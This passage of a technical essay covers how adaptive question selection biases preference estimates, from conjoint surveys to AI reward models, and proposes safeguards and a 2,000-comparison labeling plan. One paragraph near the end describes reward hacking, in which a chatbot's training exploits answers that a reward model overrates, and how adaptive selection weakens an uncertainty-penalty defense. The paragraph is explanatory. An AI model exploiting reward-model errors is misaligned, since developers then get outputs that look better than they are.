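2. If the answer is 30, the handle looks less valuable, so the more balanced next question compares a bag with a handle to one without. The answer averages 50. The program adds the 30 and puts the pocket at 80.
3. If the answer is −10, the pocket looks less valuable, so the program asks about the pocket instead. The answer averages 60. The program adds 10 and puts the handle at 70.

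The estimate for the pocket is 80 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 70. The estimate for the handle is 50 or 70, for an average of 60. Both averages are 10 too high, although the respondent's errors average zero. If the program always asked about the handle second, it would estimate the handle at 50 and the pocket at 80 or 40, which averages to the correct 60.

The result holds for any error that averages zero. If d is the true difference between the two weights and f(e) is the probability density of the first error, both estimates are too high on average by

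$$B=\int_{-d}^{\infty} e\,f(e)\,de$$

For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20, B is 7.0 when the weights differ by 10 and 1.1 when they differ by 40. B is smaller in the second case because the first answer rarely puts the features in the wrong order. Both weights rise by the same amount, so the smaller one rises by a larger percentage. The proof is in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, although its closing sentence mistakenly states the reverse.

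With more features, the program chooses from many candidate pairs, and the pair with the smallest predicted difference is often one whose difference it has underestimated. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose ten candidate pairs all have a true difference of 10, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The smallest prediction will average about 5.4, but the respondent's rating of that pair will average 10, so the program tends to raise its weights.

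Inflated weights can change a ranking. An output with one virtue worth 45 should beat an output with two virtues worth 20 each, by 45 to 40. If every weight is 6 too high, the first output loses by 51 to 52.

### What Hauser and Toubia measured

Real data came from an earlier study of laptop bags, which randomly assigned 88 people to a fixed set of questions and 80 to questions chosen by ACA. The estimated weights were 42% larger on average with ACA. People seemed to value a handle at about $28 with ACA and $16 with the fixed questions, a large enough difference to change whether a firm should sell one for $20. The effect varied by feature. With ACA, the weight on the bag's size was five times as large, but the weight on a logo was a quarter smaller.

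Different people answered the two sets, so chance differences in taste may account for part of the gap. A response effect may also contribute. Green and colleagues suggested in 1991 that people spread their ratings over the whole scale even when the program has chosen pairs that deserve ratings near the middle, which would also inflate the weights.

Simulations isolate the endogeneity bias because the true weights are known and the simulated respondents have no such habits. In one set, the true weights averaged 50 and each of 1,000 simulated people rated ten pairs.

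| How the program chose and used the questions | Average bias in the weights |
|---|---|
| ACA with utility balance | 4.21 |
| Random choice from the pairs that ACA considered equally suitable in other respects | 0.11 |
| Only pairs with the same number of features on each side | −0.25 |
| ACA's own questions, with new errors in the answers | 0.20 |

The last row is the most direct test. Hauser and Toubia kept the questions that ACA had chosen, replaced the errors in the answers with fresh ones, and estimated the weights again. The bias was no longer significant, so it came from the link between each question and the errors that had led to it, not from the questions themselves. The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions before leveling off, so a slightly longer questionnaire would not have removed it.

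Utility balance had other drawbacks. Simulated ACA questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design, meaning they measured the weights less precisely. If every pair is perfectly balanced, every correct rating is zero and would stay zero if all the weights doubled, so the answers contain little information about the overall size of the weights. This problem is specific to ratings; with plain choices, as explained earlier, close pairs can be highly informative. In the laptop study, the estimated response error was also 16% larger for ACA's questions than for the fixed ones.

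Hauser and Toubia regard the harm from endogeneity bias as moderate. They estimate the bias at 12% to 18%, compared with a response error of about 21% of total utility, and expect it to matter only for decisions that depend on precise weights. In one of their examples, an accessory for the bag costs $145 to make. Customers would pay $150, but the estimate from the biased weights is $142, so the firm would wrongly drop the accessory.

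### Pooling people who saw different questions

A second bias appears when an analyst fits one set of weights to many people's answers, even if those answers contain no errors. Suppose everyone answers the pocket-or-handle question accurately, and the program then asks each person about the feature that person values less. The direct answers about the handle come only from people who prefer the pocket. If both values are spread evenly from 20 to 80 across the population, with a mean of 50, these answers average 40. Hauser and Toubia call this *selection bias*.

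In their simulation with ten features and varied tastes, a single regression on everyone's answers gave weights that were 41% too low. The smallest weight fell from 9.3 to 3.7 and the largest from 99.9 to 63.0. According to the technical appendix, giving the same questions to new simulated people removed this bias, but replacing only the response errors did not.

The laptop data show signs of both selection bias and endogeneity bias, which acted in opposite directions. ACA's weights were 42% larger than those from the fixed questions when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately and averaged them, but 53% smaller when they fitted one regression to everybody. The two biases may not cancel, especially if people disagree more about some features than others.

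A chatbot's reward model usually pools answers from many labelers, so the risk depends on whose answers determine a person's next query. If the program sends each new pair to whichever labeler is free, a labeler's own taste has little influence on what they see. The risk is much higher if an assistant adapts its questions to each user and later feeds all the answers into one shared reward model.

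### Graded labels and plain choices

ACA's respondents said *how much* better one option was, so the size of each error went directly into the weights. Hauser and Toubia also simulated a program that adapted choice questions, in which people only pick the best option. It gave 200 simulated respondents 16 questions with four products each. The errors in the weights did not differ significantly from those with a fixed set of questions.

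This is one simulation of one polyhedral method, a type that picks questions to shrink the region of plausible weights as fast as possible. A related polyhedral method for ratings had a bias of at most 1%, so the low bias seen with plain choices may come partly from the selection rule. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) reviews adaptive choice surveys, some of which reported bias and some of which reported none. In one study of freight transport, the bias was significant when the researcher pooled respondents but not when he estimated each person separately.

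This evidence suggests that graded labels such as "much better" and "slightly better" are more exposed to the bias if a developer converts them into numbers and fits the reward model to those numbers. Hiding the grades from the selection rule would not help. In the two-feature example, the sign of the first answer is enough to choose the second question, and the bias arises when the program uses the size of that answer in the estimate.

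*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, describes a standard fit that uses only which output won. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* and PRISM data, however, include graded judgments. Neither project used an algorithm to choose queries adaptively, and it is unclear how many developers combine numerical grades with adaptive selection.

### The reply from the likelihood

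Qing Liu, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby answered Hauser and Toubia in 2007. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* appeals to the *likelihood principle*, which holds that the likelihood contains all the information in the data about a model's parameters. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data under each possible set of weights w. For an adaptive sequence of queries q and answers y, it is a product:

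$$P(y_1\mid q_1,w)\;S(q_2\mid q_1,y_1)\;P(y_2\mid q_2,w)\;S(q_3\mid q_1,y_1,q_2,y_2)\cdots$$

Here S is the probability that the program selects a particular query. It depends on the recorded queries and answers but not on the true weights, which the program is not given. The S terms are therefore the same for every w, so an analyst can drop them when finding the best-fitting weights. An error in the first answer may have led to the second query, but the calculation already includes that answer.

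An invented example with plain choices shows what this achieves. Suppose each of 1,000 labelers has a 70% chance of choosing output A, and the program asks again whenever someone chooses B. About 300 people get a second query, and 210 of them now choose A. The answers can be summarized in three ways:

- Taking each labeler's share of A choices and averaging the shares gives 80.5%.
- Keeping only each labeler's latest answer gives 91%.
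- Counting every answer gives 910 out of 1,300, which is 70%.

The third is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and it is correct even though the program asked again only after a B. A developer who rechecks surprising answers and overwrites the originals is using the second method.

The reply does not remove every bias that Hauser and Toubia found. In the two-feature example, the weights with the highest likelihood are the ones calculated above, which average 10 too high. Danaf and colleagues explain that Liu, Otter and Allenby's argument allows bias in small samples but implies that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior, a starting belief about the weights. If people's weights follow the prior, the Bayesian estimates are right on average across the population, however the program chose its questions. With only six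 answers per person, as in the *CRED* user study, the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

### Keeping all the data

The argument holds only if the analysis includes all the answers that influenced selection. Danaf and colleagues tested this for plain choices by simulating 10,000 people who chose among monthly travel plans. Each person saw 16 menus of three plans and could decline all three plans on any menu. The first two menus were random, and a program built each later menu from the person's earlier choices.

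When the researchers used every menu from the start, they found no significant bias. When they left out the two random menus, estimates from the first few adaptive menus were badly wrong. Access to public transit was worth about $100 a month to the average simulated person, but they estimated it at $191 from the third menu alone and $133 from the third and fourth. With all 14 adaptive menus, the estimate fell to $100, although the estimated variation in people's general willingness to buy a plan was still about 20% too high.

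Dropping the random menus matters here because people's tastes differ. The third menu already depends on what a person chose from the first two, so the people who see a given menu are no longer a random sample. If everyone had the same scores and the model of their answers were correct, dropping the random menus would mainly waste information.

Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia broke this condition in some of their simulations by using people's initial importance ratings to select questions and then leaving them out of the estimates. That can explain only part of the disagreement with Liu, Otter and Allenby. According to the technical appendix, the simulations in the table above used ACA's own estimation method, which includes those ratings, and still produced the bias of 4.21.

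Reward-model developers can break the condition without noticing. They may use a model trained on one batch of users' answers to choose the first queries, then fit the final, personalized model without that batch. They may also discard a labeler's early answers as practice after those answers have shaped the later queries. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a travel survey that alternates between urban and suburban trips. If the program adapts to answers about both kinds of trip, an analyst cannot safely fit a separate model to each. The same would apply to medical and casual prompts in one adaptive stream.

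### When the model of the respondent is wrong

Keeping all the answers is not enough if the formula for how people answer is wrong. The S terms still drop out of the likelihood, but the remaining terms are wrong, and the size of the resulting error depends on which queries the rule chose. Danaf and colleagues assume that the model of behavior is correct, and they list learning, fatigue and preferences that form during the survey as reasons it might not be.

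Differences in taste can cause such a failure even without response effects. Suppose half of the users prefer long answers by 2 on the reward-gap scale and half prefer short ones by 2. The program first shows each person a long and a short answer that are equally accurate. It then tests how strong their preference is by making the kind they chose less accurate, which lowers its reward by 1 for everyone. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the long answer wins this second comparison 65% of the time when it is less accurate and 35% of the time when it is more accurate.

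A reward model that assumes everyone has the same tastes would give accuracy a weight of −0.62, as if people disliked it, when the true weight is +1. If a coin flip had decided which follow-up each person saw, the same model would have estimated +0.45, which is too small but has the right sign. The fit includes all the answers, and they are all plain choices. A model that allows for individual tastes and uses both answers from each person could recover the true weight.

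Now suppose that labelers have identical tastes but use a shortcut. When two outputs are equally good, the shortcut adds a push of 0.8 toward the longer one, and when their quality differs by 3, it adds none. The reward model has a single weight for length. Assume that it already has the correct quality gaps and that the longer output is better in half of the unequal pairs. If 20% of the pairs are ties, the best-fitting weight on length is 0.44. If a selection rule raises the share of ties to 70%, the weight rises to 0.73.

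In both cases, the labelers have no real preference for length and answer each kind of pair the same way. If the model instead allowed the push to depend on the gap, it would estimate 0.8 for ties and zero for the other pairs from either mix, and the developer could ignore how the program had selected the pairs. The likelihood argument therefore protects against response effects only to the extent that the model includes them.

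Unlike the laptop bag example, the shortcut example does not require errors in the answers to influence the choice of the next pair. A fixed list with 70% ties would also give 0.73, so the bias would remain in the test that replaces the errors with new ones.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, study this kind of bias in programs that choose queries by expected information gain. Their example fits a straight line through zero, y = βx, to data that follow y = x². If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best line has β = 0.75 and a typical error of 0.11. If all the data come from near x = 1, where each point is most informative about the slope, β is 1 and the typical error over the whole range rises to 0.18. More data from near x = 1 would not reduce this error, but a model with the right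 shape would fit the whole range from either sample.

Sloman and colleagues found that the bias grows as the model's assumptions get further from the truth, and is smaller when the model assumes noisier observations. They report that these patterns also predicted the bias in a simulated preference-learning experiment. The closest equivalent for a reward model would be to assume that respondents are less reliable than expected, but no study has tested whether this limits the effect of a shared shortcut.

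In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) observe that active learning relies on its model twice, once to choose the data and once to interpret them. They divide the prediction error accordingly. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best function that the model could learn, and f̂ the one it actually learns. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]$$

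The first term comes from the wrong model, the second from limited data, and the third from their interaction. Suppose the best available model overrates an answer by 0.4. The squared error is 0.49 if the chosen data raise the estimate by 0.3, and 0.01 if they lower it by the same amount.

Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule that multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first favors queries that make the data resemble the cases the model will face later, and the second favors queries where the errors are likely to offset each other. In three simulated tasks where the model was wrong, including curve fitting and choosing when to take blood samples, the rule led to better predictions than information gain alone. In two of these tasks it did so with the least representative data of any method tested, so prediction quality depends on more than resemblance to the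 target cases.

They did not test the rule on preferences. The rule is also limited in handling response effects, because the analysis treats whatever generates the observed answers as the "true function". If labelers favor longer outputs on every pair, that habit is part of the function, and a perfect method would learn it.

### Reweighting actively chosen answers

If the program asked too often about some pairs, the developer can give those answers less weight in training. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derive weights that make the average loss on the chosen items an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole pool. For a pool of N items and M answers, the m-th answer gets the weight

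$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where q<sub>m</sub> is the probability with which the program picked that item. Suppose a developer plans to ask about 100 of 1,000 pairs. If the first pair was five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, its answer gets a weight of 0.28. If it was only a fifth as likely, the weight is 4.6. The method needs every remaining pair to have some chance of selection, which a rule that always takes the top-scoring pair does not provide. A simple fix is to pick a random pair now and then.

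The weights improved linear regression but slightly harmed image classification by a neural network with about 80,000 parameters. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the harm to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training data too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Active learning favors difficult items, which raises the training loss. Reweighting removes only the error caused by active learning.

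Reward models may be more like the neural network than the regression. Even if training changes only the final layer, a language model with seven billion parameters can supply it with 4,096 features, enough to overfit a few thousand answers. Farquhar and colleagues are more confident about reweighting for evaluating a finished model. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones, and 20% of the pairs in the pool are close. Its accuracy on the pool is 87%. On an actively chosen test set with 70% close pairs, its accuracy would appear to be 67%, and reweighting would correct that estimate to 87%.

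In 1992, the physicist David MacKay used the likelihood principle to dismiss the bias from selective sampling. Farquhar and colleagues object that his argument assumes a correctly specified model. After MacKay, researchers largely ignored the issue. Of the 15 most-cited papers that built on one influential active-learning method for images, only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

In the example with the length shortcut, reweighting the adaptive data to match the pool would reduce the weight on length from 0.73 to 0.44, the value that random queries would give. Some weight would remain because the random queries contain the shortcut too. In the example with divided tastes, reweighting by pair would change nothing, since each follow-up appears equally often. To correct the estimate, the program would have to give some people the opposite follow-up, say 20% of them at random,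 and weight each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking that follow-up given the person's first choice. The estimated weight on accuracy would then return to +0.45.

An error that survives all this can also affect a chatbot trained against the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey describes *reward hacking*, in which training finds outputs that the reward model overrates. One defense is to subtract a penalty from each score proportional to its uncertainty. But adaptive selection reduces the uncertainty on the pairs it asks about most, whether or not the answers are biased. Suppose two outputs are equally good, a constant bias of 0.4 favors one of them, and the developer subtracts twice the standard error from the estimated gap. After 100 answers, the penalty cancels the false advantage, but after 1,000, the standard error has fallen to 0.06 and an advantage of 0.27 remains.

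## Survey safeguards inside an adaptive query stream

Survey researchers often deal with order effects by shuffling the questions. Eckman and colleagues (2024) recommend the same for labeling, but only to prevent one order from affecting all labelers in the same way, since shuffling does not remove the order effects. They also hold that random ordering is incompatible with active learning.

A developer can't completely shuffle adaptively chosen pairs. Putting 2,000 pairs in random order requires knowing all of them before the first answer arrives, while an adaptive program may choose the last pair only after it has the other 1,999 answers. But the answers only have to determine which pairs come next, so the developer can still randomize the order of pairs already chosen, who judges each pair, which output comes first, and whether the next query is adaptive. How much of this randomization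 is practical depends on how many labels adaptive selection saves.

### What adaptive selection saves

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive selection with random pairs in online direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on choices, without a separate reward model, and "online" means the model being trained writes the answers. The researchers used four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The judges were three existing reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

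Their active method first picked the prompts on which the model's wording was least predictable, then took from those the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. The table gives some results for harmlessness training, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

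| Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 74% | 97% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

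With the stronger judges, active selection brought little or no gain in win rate and sometimes a clear loss. The last three rows are the fragile cases, where random selection did serious damage. Results varied so much between runs that one collapsed run out of three probably accounts for most of each drop. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent such collapses but never produced a meaningful gain in win rate. Their averages are more favorable to active selection, which had the higher win rate in all three fragile cases, by 19 to 23 points. Three runs are too few to be confident in either reading, and win rate is a poor guide here. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model ended up returning only empty answers while its win rate was above 70%.

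Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of selecting and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers almost at once. It matters much less when people answer, because reading a few dozen pairs takes far longer than three minutes. The study also provides little evidence about close pairs, because its rule favors pairs with large gaps.

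Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models for simulated robots that run, twirl a pen or find their way through a maze. They tested five ways of representing the model's uncertainty, each with 60 queries chosen either at random or by information gain. With simulated respondents, choosing by information gain significantly sped up learning for three of the five methods. The researchers' own method, the fastest to run, gained only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. Choosing by information gain increased that method's computing time only from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes.

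Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with crowd workers' labels from an earlier project. None of the five methods did better with selected queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different tastes, which a model of one person's preferences cannot represent. Random errors or shortcuts by the workers could have had the same effect. The workers had answered the queries in the earlier project's order, so the test cannot show any order effect the new selection would have caused.

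Zhao and Jun trained a small reward model on top of a fixed language model, using Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers. Their rule, which prefers pairs whose winner is still in doubt, predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design started well and then leveled off. Always picking the pair predicted to be closest started slowly and caught up. This study also used stored human choices, so the measured gain doesn't account for any harm from asking people the selected pairs in a row.

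Only a few studies have asked people questions in a computed order. The largest is the Facebook experiment, in which the computed order's early advantage soon began to shrink. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with political surveys, computed and random orders predicted equally well once respondents had answered two-thirds of the questions. Selection therefore seems to help most when each person answers few questions. Studies with AI labels, including *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the tests by Shen and colleagues, and the DPO study, can measure how selection affects training but not how it affects human answers.

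On this evidence, adaptive selection may save nothing, or it may save about half the labels. The price of randomizing follows from that. Suppose an adaptive answer is worth r random ones and a share ε of the queries is random. To learn as much as a fully adaptive program, the developer needs this many times as many answers:

$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon\,(1-1/r)}$$

When 20% of queries are chosen at random, the developer needs 11% more answers if r = 2 and 3% more if r = 1.2. If random answers were worthless, the increase would be 25%. The calculation treats the information in different answers as additive, which is only roughly true.

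### Shuffling within batches

The closest substitute for a full shuffle is to choose pairs in batches and randomize the order within each batch. An early error then cannot affect which pairs are chosen until the next batch.

Shuffling also separates a pair's rank from its place in the session. Suppose several labelers judge each pair in a batch of 40, and fatigue gradually raises their bias toward longer answers from 0 to 0.4. If the program shows the pairs from highest to lowest score, everyone judges the top pair with no bias and the bottom pair with a bias of 0.4. If each labeler gets a different random order, the bias averages 0.2 for every pair. The bias remains, as Eckman and colleagues warn, but it no longer depends on a pair's rank.

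Shuffling a batch doesn't change what all its pairs have in common. If all 40 pairs contain long answers, long answers will follow long answers in any order. A developer can limit this by requiring a mix of lengths and topics in each batch. Zhang and colleagues suggest another option for surveys, in which the algorithm chooses the questions and an expert arranges them.

Batching loses some efficiency because the program cannot use answers from a batch to choose the remaining pairs in it. Suppose ten pairs in a batch all test the same contrast between outputs, with a predicted tie and a standard error of 1. After nine answers, the variance has fallen from 1 to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.25), or 0.31, so the tenth answer adds about a third as much information as the first. A program that updated after every answer would have switched to another contrast by then. Choosing the pairs jointly, taking their overlap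 into account, avoids most of this waste.

Zhao and Jun worked in batches of 50, because waiting for one label at a time is often impractical, and still found a benefit from selection. It appears to be an open question whether shuffling a batch reduces order effects in people's comparisons.

One of Zhao and Jun's algorithms ends by asking about all the pairs from its main rounds again and fitting the final model only to the new answers, because their proof requires queries that do not depend on the answers used in the fit. The list of pairs is complete before this second pass begins, so a developer could shuffle the whole list separately for each labeler. The second pass roughly doubles the number of labels, and in their experiments with this algorithm the researchers skipped it and kept all the answers.

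### A fixed share of random queries

In the *epsilon-greedy* method, the program picks a random query with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its selection rule. Zhang and colleagues tried ε = 0.05 in a simulated survey and found no improvement in prediction. This result is weak evidence about order effects, because the simulation replayed existing answers. The simulation also treated the model of the questions as known, so random questions could not improve that model.

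Mixing in a small share of random queries does little to weaken order effects directly. Suppose a preceding adaptive query pushes the next answer by 0.4, while random queries push it equally often in either direction. The average push falls to 0.38 with 5% random queries, 0.32 with 20%, and 0.2 with 50%.

The stronger reason to include random queries is measurement. They let the developer test the reward model on ordinary pairs without reweighting, and reweight where necessary. They also serve as a comparison group. If an effect appears only after adaptive queries, it probably comes from the adaptive context.

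### One sequence, many respondents

A program can also send consecutive queries to different people. If 25 labelers take turns, each sees every twenty-fifth query, and the follow-up to one person's answer usually goes to someone else. This weakens contrast and assimilation between neighboring queries. It also removes most of the incentive to misreport, since labelers' answers hardly affect what they see next.

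Like shuffling, spreading the sequence across different people cannot help if all the queries share a feature such as length. It also replaces one source of error with another, because when a different person answers the follow-up, a difference between the two answers could come from either the outputs or the people. The method is useless for a personalized model, such as one that teaches a home robot its owner's wishes.

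The practical obstacle is waiting time, since 2,000 strictly sequential queries at about 1.6 minutes per comparison take 53 hours, with only one person working at a time. If the program divides a batch of 100 among 25 people, each judges four pairs and the batch takes about six and a half minutes. This requires either that everyone work at the same time or that batches be much larger. As with batch shuffling, no one seems to have directly tested whether spreading a sequence across people reduces order effects.

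### Pricing the respondent's effort

The safeguards so far leave the selection rule alone. Bıyık and colleagues change the rule itself by giving each query the penalty described earlier, written here as a cost c(q):

$$\text{value}(q)=I(q)-c(q)$$

Their proof that the program should stop once every question has negative value relies on the fact that a question's expected information cannot grow as other answers come in. Asking k more questions therefore cannot be worth more than k times the value of the best question now. If that value is negative, asking any number of further questions also has negative value.

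Suppose the program deducts 0.05 bits per comparison for effort. In the earlier example, the query with possible gaps of +3 and −3 provides 0.72 bits and is well worth asking. The query with possible gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 provides 0.03 bits, so the program would stop rather than ask it. This deduction removes many of the late, close pairs on which response effects do the most damage.

The proof treats the effort of answering a question as fixed, but it also holds if questions become more tiring during a session, because that only makes later questions less worthwhile. It fails if the effort can decrease, as it may after a night's sleep. If no question is worth asking a tired person, the program should therefore pause rather than stop permanently.

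Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost could also depend on how many similar questions the person has already seen. This would break up runs of similar pairs, but they did not test it. Their main test used a cost that favors pairs differing mostly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. However, favoring these pairs could leave the program with too little information about trade-offs, which it learns from pairs that differ in two or more features. With 100 simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point, but their studies with people did not include stopping.

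If labelers share a bias toward longer answers, the model can still become confident in the wrong ranking, and the program may stop there. A stopping rule can also give labelers the incentive, described earlier, to misreport, so it is safer to fix the length of each session and apply the rule to the project as a whole.

Query selection also has to account for the risk that someone quits. Zhang and colleagues, whose computed order lost more respondents, cite a 2017 proposal by Early and colleagues to weigh a question's information against the chance of dropout. Suppose a contested first pair provides 0.30 bits but causes 10% of people to leave, and the 20 queries after it would provide 0.1 bits each. The expected loss from dropout is 0.20 bits, so the pair's net value is 0.10 bits. A milder first pair that provides 0.20 bits and causes 2% to leave has a net value of 0.16 bits. The contested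 pair can come later, when fewer queries would be lost if someone quit.

### Split ballots and repeats

All these safeguards leave some bias, so a developer needs a way to measure it while the program runs. Split-ballot tests fit easily into an adaptive stream. The selection rule picks the pair, and the developer then randomizes the wording, the order of the outputs or whether the screen has a tie button.

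Such tests can be more sensitive in an adaptive stream than in a random one. Suppose position pushes choices by 0.4 toward the first output, and 100 people see a pair in each order. On a tied pair, A wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, a difference of nearly three standard errors. On a pair with a gap of 3, the shares are 97% and 93%, a difference of just over one standard error.

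The two versions should share one stream. If both groups' answers update the same reward model, the groups continue to see comparable pairs, and the test measures the direct effect of the version on the answer. If each version has its own stream, the groups soon see different pairs. The difference between their answers then also includes the later effects of early answers, as with Ana and Ben, whose identical tastes led to different estimates. Separate streams can measure this total effect, but only if the developer runs many of them, because two streams with 1,000 answers each are only two observations.

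Repeated items test whether the same person makes the same choice again. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, repeats in separate sessions can reveal non-attitudes, equivalent items with different wording can reveal constructed preferences, and randomized presentation can reveal satisficing. They do not specify how many repeated items a project needs.

The developer should repeat both adaptive and random queries, because a single agreement rate is hard to interpret. Suppose people repeat their choice on 80% of the adaptive queries and 90% of the random ones. With n repeats of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

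$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}+\frac{0.9\times0.1}{n}}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}$$

With 50 repeats of each, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true difference of 10 points is only 1.4 standard errors. A standard significance test would detect it less than a third of the time. With 200 of each, the standard error is 3.5 points and the test would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

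Even a clear difference does not prove that adaptive selection has made people careless, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts less agreement on closer pairs. Someone who picks the better output with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 90% at a reward gap of 2.9 and 80% at a gap of 2.1, so a modest difference in closeness could explain the whole drop. The developer should therefore compare each agreement rate with the rate the fitted model predicts. If agreement falls short of the prediction only on adaptive queries, that suggests an effect of the stream.

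The developer has to choose the repeats at random and keep both answers. Rechecking and replacing only surprising answers creates the bias described in the previous section. Repeats also cannot reveal a shortcut that a person uses every time, or a different understanding of the question, because the person's answers can still be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

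### Interviews, incentives and session length

Talking to people before the project starts makes misunderstandings of this kind easier to find. Eckman and colleagues say survey teams spend weeks or months on *cognitive interviews*, which test whether people understand the questions as intended. The teams then launch the survey with a small group to check response rates, "don't know" answers and response times. Eckman and colleagues expect such testing to improve labeling instructions, but cite no experiment that shows it.

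The pretest for an adaptive project has to include close pairs. Random pairs will mostly seem easy, so the instructions may fail only later, when the program has settled the easy cases. The developer can use an existing reward model to find likely close pairs. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a broad pilot survey to find informative questions that few people skip.

The evidence on incentives is better and comes mostly from market research. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) reports two laboratory and two online experiments on products ranging from pizza to fitness trackers. With incentives, participants' choices could determine which product they received. In the adaptive version, participants first built their ideal product, then screened similar ones, and then chose between the remaining ones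 in a knockout tournament.

Adaptive questions without incentives predicted real choices about as well as fixed questions with incentives. Combining adaptive questions with incentives gave the best predictions but took the longest. Incentives made people deliberate more but did not necessarily make their preferences more consistent. Adaptive questions made the survey more enjoyable. The benefit of incentives varied widely across the earlier studies that Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues review. In one study of Chinese dinners, incentives raised the share of correctly predicted choices from 26% to 48%. In a test with movie streaming, the share was 90% without incentives and 89% with them.

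A chatbot developer can give people's choices real consequences by letting them keep and use the answer they choose, or by setting up their assistant according to their choices. A bonus for agreeing with other labelers instead rewards guessing what others will say.

The same experiments suggest that shorter sessions are not always better. With fixed questions, long interviews with many choices did not always improve prediction. In the adaptive version, which took even longer, the later choices tended to improve prediction further, even though the tournament had made them harder. Participants were choosing products they could picture and might want, so this may not hold for paid labelers who have already compared dozens of pairs of chatbot answers. A developer can test this by randomly assigning labelers to shorter and longer sessions.

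### A plan for 2,000 comparisons

The following plan is for a shared reward model. It uses ten people for the interviews and 25 labelers for the rest, and assumes the developer can pay for a total of 2,000 human comparisons.

| Purpose | Comparisons | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest interviews | 50 | 10 people talk through 5 pairs each, including close ones |
| Random start | 150 | 6 pairs per labeler, to fit the first reward model |
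| Adaptive queries | 1,120 | 80 in each of 14 batches |
| Random queries in the stream | 280 | 20 in each of the 14 batches |
| Repeats of adaptive queries | 200 | 8 per labeler, several days later |
| Repeats of random queries | 200 | 8 per labeler, mixed with the adaptive repeats |

Each batch contains 100 pairs in random order, four per labeler, and a coin flip decides which output comes first. The labelers judge the starting pairs and batches 1 to 7 in one session of about 55 minutes, and batches 8 to 14 in another of about 45. The break helps separate the effects of fatigue from those of closer pairs, since batch 8 probably has closer pairs than batch 7 but goes to rested people. Everyone receives the same number of pairs regardless of their answers. After each batch, the program checks whether the best remaining pairs are worth the effort. If not, it replaces the adaptive queries with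 random ones.

The repeats come last, in a session of about 25 minutes. The developer draws both kinds of repeats from the 14 batches, so that their delays are similar, and keeps each output in its original position. By this point the list no longer depends on new answers, so the developer can fully shuffle it for every labeler, as Eckman and colleagues recommend.

Two split-ballot tests need no extra comparisons. The first uses the coin flips to estimate the position effect. With 1,120 adaptive queries, the share of wins for the first position has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The second compares adaptive queries by the type of query that came before them, which is also random. About 224 will follow a random query and 896 will follow another adaptive one. If adaptive neighbors push choices on close pairs toward the longer answer by 0.4, the share of choices for the longer answer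 will differ between the two groups by about 10 points, with a standard error of 3.7.

The random queries can both test the reward model and train it, because the program predicts each answer before training on it. The 100 random queries in the last five batches measure the model's accuracy with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, if the accuracy is near 80%.

If an adaptive answer gives as much information as two random ones, the plan collects about 15% less information than making every query after the random start adaptive. If it gives as much as 1.2 random answers, the loss is 7%. These figures count a repeat as equal to a new answer, which slightly overstates the information from repeats.

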